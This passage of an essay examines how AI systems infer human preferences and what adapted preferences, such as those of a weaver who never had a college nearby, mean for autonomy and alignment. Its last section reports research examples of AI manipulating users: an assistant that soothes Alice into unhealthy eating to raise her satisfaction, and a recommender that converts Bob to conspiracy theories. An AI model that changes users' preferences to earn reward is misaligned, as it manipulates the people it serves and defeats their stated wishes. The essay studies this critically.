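where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula independently. The two fields explain the noise differently. To an economist, someone who occasionally does what she seems to value less probably had a reason that isn't in the data. Machine-learning researchers often build the randomness into what the person is supposed to be maximising. The method works well enough for large commercial uses. Google Maps fitted a model of this kind to 110 million trips, and its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24% on the company's measure of quality.

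Suppose Ines chooses her work anew each season and β is 1. Weaving is worth 1 to her and farm work 0. Teaching is worth 2 to her if she hasn't adapted to the lack of a college, and 0 if she has. While the college is out of reach, she can choose only weaving or farm work, so the value of teaching doesn't affect the probability of either choice. Both hypotheses predict weaving with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, so even forty years of such choices wouldn't change the odds between them.

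When a college opens nearby, the predictions come apart:

| | Weaving | Farm work | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| College closed, either hypothesis | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| College open, not adapted | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| College open, adapted | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

If Ines now chooses teaching, that choice favours "not adapted" by about 3 to 1. If she chooses weaving, it favours "adapted" by about 2.4 to 1, and three such choices in a row favour it by about 13 to 1. The strength of the evidence depends on how reliably she chooses. With β at 0.5, a choice of teaching would favour "not adapted" by less than 2 to 1.

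The formula does not account for adaptation, because U(c) is the same whatever else is in C, whereas an adapted person's scores depend on what her option set used to contain. This matters when economists use estimated preferences to predict how people will respond to untried policies. In an example from Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car buyers wanted under a very high tax on new cars, then computed what they would do under lower taxes. If the high prices had also made some Danes indifferent to cars, the predictions would still be based on that indifference, even though cars would now be cheaper.

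### What a free choice leaves open

When Ines turns down the open college, the calculation favours "adapted" only because the example allows only two explanations. A woman who would have found teaching dull wherever she grew up would also value it at 0 and choose it 21% of the time. The choice shows roughly how much Ines values teaching now, but not whether the distance to the old college is the reason.

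Consider two women for whom the missing college lowered the value of teaching from 2 to 0. One spends some weeks in a classroom, asks herself why she never thought of teaching before, and decides that she still prefers weaving. The other never considers the question. Both now value weaving at 1 and the other two jobs at 0, so the model predicts the same choices from them in every option set, and their choices of work can't show which of them reflected. Yet on a view that requires actual reflection, only the first woman's preference is her own. Free choices among good options therefore don't reveal whether a preference is autonomous.

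The weeks Ines spends in the classroom are behaviour too. A record that included them would help to distinguish variant A, in which she never reflects, from variant B, in which she examines both jobs. It wouldn't distinguish B from C, in which she judges the jobs by the standards of her upbringing, because she could spend the same weeks in the same classroom in both variants.

Choices also reveal only differences in value between options. If we add 10 to every score, the probability of each choice stays the same. A woman choosing between a violent home at −10 and the street at −11 therefore has the same choice probabilities as Ines choosing between weaving at 1 and farm work at 0. Sen and Nussbaum worried that contentment hides deprivation, but choices can hide it even when the person is miserable.

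The same problem is worse for sequences of choices. An observer can add any amount to the reward he assigns a person for being in a situation, as long as he subtracts the discounted amount he expects to add in the next one. Over a whole life the additions and subtractions cancel, except for the first addition, which she gets whatever she does, so the changes don't affect which choices are best for her. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that behaviour leaves the reward function undetermined in this way "regardless of how rich the data is".

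### Getting the options wrong

So far, the program has had correct information about when the college was closed. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) ask what happens when a program is wrong about what the person could have chosen. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

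Suppose a program makes the same mistake about Ines and assumes that she could have gone to the college all along. Each season at the loom then seems to favour "adapted" by 2.4 to 1, and ten seasons favour it by about 5,000 to 1. The correct ratio is 1 to 1. The program would be nearly certain that she doesn't want to teach, although she had not yet had the chance to.

Freedman and colleagues tested several mistakes of this kind in simulation. A simulated person crosses a grid with patches of lava by the best route open to her. A robot infers what she cares about, but assumes she had a different set of routes to choose from. The robot's loss is how much worse it then did than if it had known her real options. When the best route really was open to her and the robot only imagined extra ones, the average loss was slightly below zero, meaning the mistake helped a little. When the best route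 was one that only the robot imagined, the average loss was 0.23. When the robot also overlooked some of her real routes, it rose to 2.06. The typical loss was zero in every group, and the 2.06 average comes mostly from a few very large losses, the worst of them nearly 25.

They suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options. This is reasonable protection against the disasters, but poor advice for adaptation. If the program wrongly assumes that Ines could have taught, it becomes more confident that she didn't want to. That conclusion is correct if she would never have wanted to teach, but false if she would have loved it, in which case her best option was never open to her. People whose preferences raise the question of adaptation are often in this second position.

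The philosopher Baber pointed out that Vasanti chose a home where she was beaten over the street, where she would not be. If a program wrongly assumes that she could have had a home without beatings, it will infer that she likes being beaten. Freedman and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation where a person had only two bad routes. She took the one with slightly less lava, and the robot inferred that she was seeking lava.

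Such mistakes are easy to detect only if the person chooses something that the program treated as impossible. There also isn't always a plain fact about what her options were. The shopper could have reached the cheaper peanuts but hadn't noticed them. In C, Ines could enrol at the college but may be unable to take seriously any work that doesn't leave something she can hold. Each season she spends weaving counts as evidence that she prefers it to teaching only if the designers include teaching in her option set. They therefore have to decide whether a narrow upbringing removes an option, and Christman and Stoljar disagree about how to decide that.

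### Preferences and departures from rationality

These calculations also assume that Ines mostly chooses what she values more. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her biases. The observer knows her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation, and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

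The paper's first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour. The result goes further than the example of the closed college, since it holds even for an observer who already knows what Ines would do if a college opened.

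One might hope to exclude such planners by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They describe three explanations that fit any behaviour whatever:

- the person values nothing, and just behaves this way;
- she values doing exactly what she does, and always takes the most rewarding action;
- she hates doing exactly what she does, and always takes the least rewarding action.

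A short program can construct each of these explanations from the behaviour alone, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation we would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify Ines's biases and how strong each one is, though this claim about its length is a conjecture. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also turns any explanation into another of about the same length, with the opposite aims.

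A less artificial example of theirs is a poker player who holds a full house and calls. She loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds two particular cards. She may want to win his money and be calling because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds those cards. The call makes sense in both cases, even though her aims are opposite.

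Nobody believes that Ines hates weaving and unfailingly does what she hates. We reject that explanation because of assumptions we share about people, which her behaviour alone doesn't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small number of them would let a system infer the rest from data.

That hope seems reasonable for many ordinary biases, but adaptation is harder because the competing explanations are both sensible. One is that Ines no longer values teaching and is choosing well. The other is that teaching would still suit what she values, but she has formed a habit of passing over anything that used to be out of reach. With suitable parameters, the two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. The difference still matters for how others treat her, since a friend who believed the second would encourage her to visit the college.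 The assumptions people share don't settle which is right, since philosophers who agree about all the facts of such a case still disagree about whether the preference is her own.

### Models of biased choosers

Researchers can specify a few known biases and infer them together with the preferences, instead of allowing every possible planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. They represented temptation by dividing the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which has a discounted value of only 55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because their discounted values are 3.44 and 3.23. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

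In one of their examples, someone eats at a doughnut shop on two occasions and at a vegetarian café on a third. A model without temptation infers that he prefers doughnuts. Their model, which includes temptation, assigns a probability of 0.59 to the explanation that he prefers the café but sometimes gives in to doughnuts on the way. In another example, a walker's route makes sense if he was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

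Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the same walks. When 120 of them rated possible explanations, they gave the highest ratings to the ones about giving in to temptation or avoiding it, much as the model had. This is good evidence that the model makes the same assumptions people make about each other. It can't show that those assumptions are true of the walker, because the walker was a drawing on a grid and not a real person.

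The model could represent the fox's false belief about the grapes but not the loss of his wish for them, because its utilities stay fixed. A designer could add a term for an interest that fades while an option is closed. The designer would still have to decide whether the system should act on the old value of teaching or the present one, and could not settle this with any amount of data about Ines's choices.

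*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models of behaviour as wrong in most applications. It mentions two remedies, adding detail to the models by hand and learning them from data. Both need a prior view about what counts as a mistake.

The forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes taking that view from the person herself. Something counts as a bias only if she regards it as one at some level, and her higher-order preferences override her lower-order ones. This suits someone who is prejudiced and wishes he weren't, but it would serve the wife in Friedman's example badly. She condemns her own reluctance to wash the dishes, so the system would classify it as a bias and help her to obey.

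### Values that a person has never been able to show

Ines couldn't show what she thought of teaching while the college was closed, but a system might have inferred it from other things she cares about. People care about far more than their actions reveal, and de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the resulting difficulty the value generalisation problem. Hardly anyone has had to show that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, yet we confidently assume this of strangers because we know they value their health.

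The proposed solution is to infer values from other values. An outcome's value to a person is its intrinsic value plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 40% to 10%. Vaccination is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to her, but would be worth nothing if she believed she was already immune. An ordinary utility function represents how much she values the vaccine, but not why she values it.

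This could help with Ines. If a system knew that she enjoyed showing apprentices how to set up a loom, liked children and wanted a steady wage, it might predict that teaching would be worth 2 to her. If the college then opened and she showed no interest, the mismatch could mean that she held a false belief about teachers, that she had adapted to the lack of a college, or that the system had missed something else she values, such as quiet.

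This clue disappears if her upbringing also shaped her other values. In C, the system would learn her rule about work you can hold in your hands, correctly predict that she places little value on teaching, and find no mismatch. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he believes smoking is harmless, and leaves the question open. The paper doesn't discuss values that people have adapted to their circumstances, and its method would treat such values like any others.

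In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) infer how much weight a person gives to each of several named values. In one of their simulations, travellers who care to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency choose routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. One traveller gave these values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The algorithm inferred weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, but still reproduced the traveller's routes almost perfectly. Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so someone who only wants to arrive early can appear to care about the environment.

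Closed options can create correlations of this kind. While the only college was several days away, becoming a teacher meant leaving home, so a girl who loved her family and a girl who loved the loom would both have stayed and woven. With a college nearby, their choices would differ, but those choices wouldn't reveal whether either love was adaptive. The method assumes that people choose rationally by fixed weights, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a static dataset won't track values that change. New data would give new weights without showing why they had changed.

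Some changes in behaviour come from learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still finding out what she likes, such as a film-goer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer can assume only that her average loss from bad choices eventually vanishes, he can learn which option is best for her. However, the paper proves that he can't reliably learn how much better it is. In the noisy model, by contrast, how often Ines takes farm work indicates how strongly she prefers weaving. If she tries everything and then settles on weaving, the observer won't know whether a slightly higher wage would have led her to teach instead.

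This fits Ines's weeks in the classroom better than a model of someone who already knows what she likes. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner is discovering a fixed, true reward function, whereas adaptation changes that function.

Other recent work shares Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to treating preferences as static. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods for training language models treat preferences as homogeneous as well as static, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that it is unclear which layer of a person's preferences should have authority.

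Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, which holds that people act by answering questions such as what a person like them does in a situation like this, and that their tastes emerge from experience and culture. This describes Ines at sixteen rather well. She may have woven because that is what a weaver's niece in a weaving village does, without having any score for teaching in her mind. But if tastes normally arise this way, the theory explains adapted and ordinary preferences alike, and something else has to determine which of them are her own.

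### Evidence beyond the choices themselves

Opening the college was informative because it gave Ines a new option. Her response tells us much less if she doesn't know about the college, or if she pictures teaching as a man shouting at frightened children. Giving her accurate information shows whether she prefers not to teach or is mistaken about what teaching involves. If she applies as soon as a neighbour describes the new college, her earlier weaving is weak evidence of what she wanted. If she still isn't interested, a false belief of that kind is unlikely to be the reason, but adaptation or an inherited rule may be.

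Delay helps to identify temptation. Suppose that Ines says every spring that she will enrol in the autumn, and every autumn goes back to weaving. Under the model of Evans and colleagues, this pattern would suggest that she values teaching but gives in to the comfort of familiar work when autumn comes. If she had stopped valuing teaching, we would expect her to turn it down in spring as well. A longer delay could show whether an adapted preference fades once its cause has gone. If she turns the college down in its first year and enrols in its fifth, her interest may have recovered, though living near the college for those years could also have given her a new interest.

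Knowing Ines's history would help an observer judge whether the closed college caused her preference. An old letter in which she begged to go there would be strong evidence that she once wanted to teach. Without one, an observer might compare her village with a similar town that has always had a college. Suppose that 60 of every 100 girls in the town want to teach, but only 20 of every 100 in the village do. If the two groups started out alike, and those 20 would have wanted to teach in either place, then 40 of the 80 uninterested village girls would have wanted to teach had they grown up in the town. There is then about an even chance that Ines is one of them, which is more than her own choices could establish. But the comparison concerns only how her preference began, and she may have made it her own since.

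Her stated reasons give some evidence of what she has done with the preference since then. In B, she can report what the teachers disliked about their job and why that mattered to her, while in C she keeps returning to the rule. People can invent reasons afterwards, and *Learning (meta-)preferences* points out that when statements and choices conflict, nothing in this kind of learning determines which of them a system should believe. Still, the two adapted women who made the same choices of work in every option set would probably give different answers if asked why they had never become teachers.

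## Learning from people's reflection as well as their choices

If two women make the same choices but would give different reasons for never having become teachers, an obvious way to learn the difference is to ask them. The right questions depend on what makes a preference a person's own, so each of the main views about autonomy has different implications for the designers of a system that learns from Ines.

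### The evidence each view requires

On a formation view, the designers need to know how her preference for weaving arose. Elster would want to know whether the closed college caused it. On the deliberative account, they would need to know whether she had any sense of other work at sixteen. A full record would have to begin in childhood, and few people would accept that much surveillance. Without a record, the designers have to rely on her memory, and if her interest in teaching faded over ten years, she may sincerely report that she never had any. Colburn's test is easier to apply, because the designers can tell her what probably caused her preference and see whether she keeps it.

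On a reflection view, a system that learns people's values needs evidence that they endorse their preferences. If the view requires actual reflection, the weeks that Ines spends in a classroom in variant B provide that evidence, and a system could also prompt her to reflect. If a disposition to endorse is enough, the system has to predict what she would say if she reflected. Her choices alone won't support that prediction, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same choices fit opposite accounts of what a person wants.

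Continuing-control views require repeated checks, because a person can lose control of a preference that began well, as Alice did with her desire for heroin. On Weimer's condition, the checks should follow news that bears on the preference. Asking Ines after the college opens whether she still likes weaving would show whether she can take in something unexpected, whereas asking her every January would mostly show that she is consistent.

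Content views need a standard that can't come from Ines's own preferences. Nussbaum needs a list of central goods, and Raz needs an account of which options are adequate. The designers could ask Ines what belongs on the list, but if her answer were final, a woman who had learned to expect very little would get a very low standard. Somebody else has to choose the standard and defend it to people who disagree.

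The best-known proposals for going beyond observed choices are mostly designed to find out what people endorse. This may be because a system can get evidence of endorsement by asking people, but can't establish their childhood history or a theory of justice that way.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) gave an early statement of the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he considered what an AI far more capable than people should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his "volition", which is for box B because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

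The proposal extends this to humanity. The AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. A strong and settled wish of 10% of people might block a weak and confused preference of 60%, so agreement isn't decided by majority vote.

Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation has moved from the actual person. The distance is short if the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, medium if they would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. He also assesses reliability by "spread", which is high when nobody can predict what a person would want, and "muddle", which is high when the person's wishes contradict each other.

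The idea of distance partly answers Rosati's worry that a better-informed adviser might be too unlike the person to speak for her. It takes only a short extrapolation to conclude that Ines would want to hear about a new college, but a much longer one, with a good deal of spread, to conclude that she would come to love teaching after ten years in a school.

Yudkowsky thinks we shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily accept, and that a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say. He doesn't apply this rule to an extremely powerful AI, because granting a dangerous wish after a warning could kill people. An assistant that suggests jobs to a weaver seems much more like a friend than like such an AI.

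The part about the people we wish we were is a problem when preferences are adapted. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, which seems right. But the same step would also remove the reluctance that the wife in Friedman's example wishes she didn't feel. If she first learned more about how other women live, she might stop wishing it away. The result depends on how the procedure combines its steps, which the essay doesn't specify.

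Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to put such an abstract ideal into practice. A more modest approach is to help actual people reflect and then record what they say.

### A dialogue that prompts reflection

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this. They start from psychological research suggesting that, in unfamiliar situations, people construct their preferences instead of recalling ones they already have. Their method, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, uses a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to interview someone about a value such as respectfulness, and then to judge new behaviour on that person's behalf.

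The first part of the interview should help her work out what she thinks:

- The system sorts recordings of a software agent's behaviour into groups of similar ones and picks the most typical recording from each group.
- She says whether the agent behaves respectfully in each of these, and why.
- The language model guesses which features of the behaviour she is relying on and suggests others that she could consider.
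- She responds to the guesses and suggestions. If they change her mind, she goes back to the recordings.

Once her view is stable, the system searches for cases it can't yet classify reliably. For each recording in a second pool, the model estimates the probability p₁ that the behaviour is respectful by her standards and the probability p₀ that it isn't. Its uncertainty is 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, which is 0.2 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 when they are equal. She explains her verdict on the recording with the highest uncertainty, and the process repeats until the uncertainty falls below a threshold. After that, the model classifies any new behaviour using the whole conversation.

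Blair and colleagues tried the method with 30 people from the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 of them judged whether an agent gathering apples among other agents' orchards behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in dilemmas where either course could harm someone. To save time, each person could go through each loop only once. Afterwards everyone labelled 50 cases, and the researchers tested the system's predictions on 20 of them that it had not learned from.

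The most useful comparison is with a version that chose examples in the same way and collected explanations, but held no reflective dialogue. In the orchard study, accuracy was 68% with the dialogue and 59% without it. In the car study, it was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. The accuracy measure gives respectful and disrespectful cases equal weight, so guessing would score about 50%. The car study had only nine participants, so its gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 27 percentage points.

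Blair and colleagues also trained small neural networks on 30 labelled examples from each person. In the orchard study these reached 59%, below the dialogue method, which needed only four examples per person. But on the car dilemmas the best network reached 79%, well above the dialogue's 65%. A network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48% on the orchards, where people disagreed a lot about what respect requires, and 77% on the cars, where they disagreed less. The dialogue therefore seems most useful when people differ and examples are scarce.

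It does show people alternatives they may never have considered, but only alternative ways of judging an agent. Someone who cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard might hear that she could also consider whether it cleared up rubbish before taking apples. In the interviews, five people in the orchard study said such suggestions had made them reconsider their idea of respect. Nobody showed them another way to live or asked where their idea of respect had come from.

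A similar interview about work might still help Ines in variant C, where she judges weaving and teaching by the rule that honest work leaves behind something you can hold. She has already seen the classroom, but she lacks another way to judge it. The model's questions might include whether it matters what people can do once the work is finished. A question can't affect her as much as watching a boy learn to read, but it might change what she notices as she watches.

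The results are hard to interpret because people labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so the system was predicting views that it had helped to form. Its accuracy may have improved because people explained themselves better, or because they had adopted the model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues favour the first explanation, reporting that the method did better than the alternatives even when participants' opinions were fixed. Having people label the same cases before and after the dialogue would have tested this more directly. Predicting someone's endorsement also doesn't make it trustworthy, since the endorsement of Hill's Deferential Wife, who always puts her husband first, would be very easy to predict.

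### Telling a value from a passing preference

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think that the trouble starts with how systems represent what people care about. In a preference ranking, a woman who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Written statements don't solve this, because people also write down slogans. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which restrict in advance what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. It describes four kinds of restriction:

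- by content or form, for example by counting only criteria that are part of living well, which excludes money that someone wants for the sake of something else;
- by connection to practice, so that a value must have come from grappling with moral situations, or people must accept it as justifying what they do;
- by fitness, which favours considerations that prove good from many standpoints and in many contexts, as honesty tends to;
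- by improvement, so that a new value must correct an error or omission in an old one, or explain which of two conflicting values should win and when.

Suppose someone spends every evening scrolling through videos. A system that learns from her choices will infer that she wants more videos. If it asks her what makes an evening good, she may say feeling close to people, and the scrolling then looks like a poor substitute for what she values.

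The paper's main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would attend to when choosing a reply. Some people who first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible against abortion found on reflection that they cared whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and the method combines these judgements into a graph to find the values people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

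Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. The restrictions seem well suited to excluding fads and compulsions, but adaptation can also produce lasting values. Ines's rule in C is a lasting preference. She holds it for its own sake, the people around her accept it as a reason, and it works equally well for potters and carpenters. The wife in Friedman's example could say much the same about obedience.

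The improvement test is more promising. Suppose somebody suggests to Ines that good work leaves someone better off. This would explain both why cloth is worth making and why she hesitated over the letters her neighbour can now write to his daughter, whereas her old rule explains only the cloth. She might well accept the idea as an improvement, judging by what she already cares about.

But someone has to make the suggestion, and Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with an AI system it becomes hard to distinguish what a user would have said on her own from what she merely accepted. Their warning is about methods that store values as plain text, but it seems to apply to Moral Graph Elicitation too, because a language model conducts those interviews.

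### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a system should aim at any improved version of a person's preferences. They accept that it can aim at her informed preferences when she is only learning facts or thinking harder. This stops working when her preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. Her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones, so a system can't choose between them on that basis.

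They would align each system with standards that suit its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. On their account, a good assistant takes into account its limited knowledge of what a person wants, and doesn't assume that a preference from one context holds in another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without deciding which is best. It lets her values change through exploration and reflection without manipulating them, and it respects other people's values. The assistant still has to learn what she prefers, but it uses her preferences as information about how to help.

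They argue that training from human feedback already works partly like this. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would personally enjoy.

For Ines, the advantage is that nobody has to settle whether her preference is autonomous. A good careers adviser would tell her about the new college either way, because she has never had one nearby.

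The 2026 paper *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* supports the criticism of preferences with a review of 94 papers, collected by starting from four influential ones. Its researchers found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. They also classed 53% as treating values as static, but that figure is shaky because pairs of annotators agreed on this question only 51% of the time, compared with about 86% on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles.

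The paper recommends learning from anthropologists, who study values in the situations that give them meaning. It doesn't propose role standards. Learning from anthropologists would probably improve a system's understanding of Ines. A good description of her village would include the rule about honest work and how people there use it to honour one another. But it would give the system no reason to question the rule, because a faithful description of what a community values includes whatever the community has adapted to.

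### Whether agreement avoids the problem

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate its standards, but those people have adapted preferences too. Suppose Ines's village sets the rules for a careers assistant before the college opens. Everyone agrees that it should help young people find work within a day's walk, because nobody still wants anything further away. The procedure is fair, but the assistant will never mention a college several days' travel away to a girl who might have found some way to go.

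*Position* (2026) raises a similar worry. It opposes aligning AI with aggregated human preferences on the grounds that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. The village's agreement is also coherent and locally legitimate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two accounts of what makes an agreement fair. On the first, an agreement may be fair if everyone benefits compared with a fair starting position. Adaptation weakens this test if people judge the benefits for themselves, because someone who expects very little will count a small improvement as a good deal. The second account requires standards that nobody could reasonably reject. It handles adaptation better, because a girl who is happy with the rule about a day's walk could still have reasonable grounds for rejecting it. But to say what those grounds are, we need a view about what she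 is entitled to, of the kind Nussbaum's list supplies, so this sort of agreement can't replace a content view.

It helps if the people negotiating have different histories. Someone from a town with a college would probably notice what the village rule leaves out. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a study by Bergman and colleagues in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI, and their rules differed from the developers'. Li also warns that the quality of participation may depend on a community's social infrastructure. People in the places with the fewest options may then have the least influence over the standards.

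So agreed standards are still subject to the problem of adaptation, but they make it easier to discuss. People can argue in public about whether a careers assistant should mention distant colleges without judging any particular weaver's mind.

### Deferring, asking and discounting

Suppose the college has now opened near Ines, and an assistant chooses which notices about work to show her. It knows only that she has been weaving for nineteen years. It could accept her preference as it is and show her only weaving jobs, which would keep her from an option she never had before. It could discount her preference and steer her into teaching, which would override her. Or it could keep showing her weaving jobs and include a notice about the college, or ask her about teaching first.

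Some invented numbers help to compare these. Weaving is worth 1 to Ines. If she looked into teaching, she would find it worth 2 with probability q, and otherwise 0. Showing her only weaving therefore loses 1 if teaching would have suited her, and steering her into teaching loses 1 if it wouldn't. Suppose that an extra notice is a nuisance worth 0.02, and that if teaching would suit her, there is a 30% chance that the notice leads her to find out. A proper conversation costs her 0.10 but raises that chance to 60%. The expected losses are:

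| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Show only weaving | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Steer her into teaching | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Include a notice | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Ask her first | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Asking is best when there is serious doubt about what she would prefer, and a notice is best when there is only a little. Steering is never the best option here, even though the table doesn't count the wrong of overriding her against it. That wrong was Khader's worry about officials who decide that women lack autonomy. Steering would be best only if the assistant were already fairly sure that teaching would suit her, and it can't be sure of that from her nineteen years of weaving with no college nearby.

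For a related reason, Yudkowsky's essay wanted an AI to keep people's options open where it couldn't predict what they would decide. He thought that distant extrapolations should count more as warnings than as instructions. By the same reasoning, the possibility that Ines would love teaching is a good reason to keep the college in view but a poor one to enrol her. However, if the college takes nobody over forty, an assistant that defers for five years will have let the option close, so it should ask her before then. An assistant also can't preserve an option that doesn't exist, so this policy would have done very little for Vasanti, who had nowhere to go until someone provided a refuge.

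Asking has its own difficulties. If Ines has never thought about teaching and the assistant asks whether she would like to do it, her "no" may be as unreflective as her original preference. Offering to arrange a morning in the classroom would be more useful, and in C the assistant would have to ask about her rule as well. The way it asks may also push her towards an answer. And a man who has tea every morning doesn't want to discuss whether he would still like it after reflection. It seems sensible to keep such questions for choices that are very important and hard to reverse, especially when the person's options have recently changed.

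The assistant should discount Ines's years at the loom as evidence about whether she would have wanted to teach, but that doesn't justify giving her wish to weave less weight when deciding whether to help her. A formation theorist might object that her wish deserves less deference if it isn't really her own. But the theorist has no better preference of hers to put in its place, since nobody knows whether she would have wanted to teach.

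The assistant can therefore be very unsure whether Ines would prefer teaching and still order her yarn on the day she asks for it. In variant A, where she never reflects on her work, she may glance at the notice about the college and go back to the loom. The assistant should keep ordering her yarn. If the college later starts an evening course she could take while still weaving, the assistant should mention that too.

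## Systems that change the preferences they learn from

An assistant that chooses which notices Ines sees also affects what she will want in a few years. Suppose that weaving and teaching are each worth 1 to her when the assistant starts work. It guesses, with no basis, that she prefers weaving, and shows her only looms, yarn sales and weavers' fairs. If her interest in teaching fades by a fifth each year because nothing reminds her of it, teaching will be worth about 0.11 to her after ten years. In the noisy model of choice with β at 1, she would pick weaving over teaching half the time at the start and 71% of the time after ten years, so her later choices would support the assistant's guess.

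A system that infers preferences from behaviour and uses them to decide what people see creates a feedback loop, because what people see helps to form the preferences it observes next. If designers score the system by how satisfied people are, it can score well by inferring what someone wants and supplying it, or by changing what she wants into something easier to supply. Nobody has to intend the change, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

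Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its training rewarded her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging good habits did. So the assistant soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what it did. Her endorsement is weak evidence that the assistant treated her well, since the soothing also produced the endorsement.

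### A reward function that can change

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a system's actions change the world and a fixed reward function scores the results. The model of Carroll and colleagues also lets actions change the person. Her "cognitive state", θ, includes whatever affects her evaluations, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. When the system takes action a in situation s, the model gives the probability of each new situation s′ and new cognitive state θ′:

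T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The same action can therefore get different scores from the same person, depending on which of her cognitive states does the scoring.

In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first. He scores doing nothing at 10 and a conspiracy theory at −100. But a single showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores another one at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original state at the next step. Over ten steps, the totals are:

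| Preferences that do the scoring | Do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 100 | −1,000 |
| The preferences he has at each step | 100 | 800 |
| The preferences he ends up with | 100 | 1,000 |

If we add up Bob's satisfaction at the time of each showing, the first counts as −100 and the other nine add 900. After three steps, converting him already gives a total of 100, compared with 30 for not converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this method, because each click reflects the user's state when he clicks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to using final preferences, because people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, when flattery or a false air of authority may already have influenced them.

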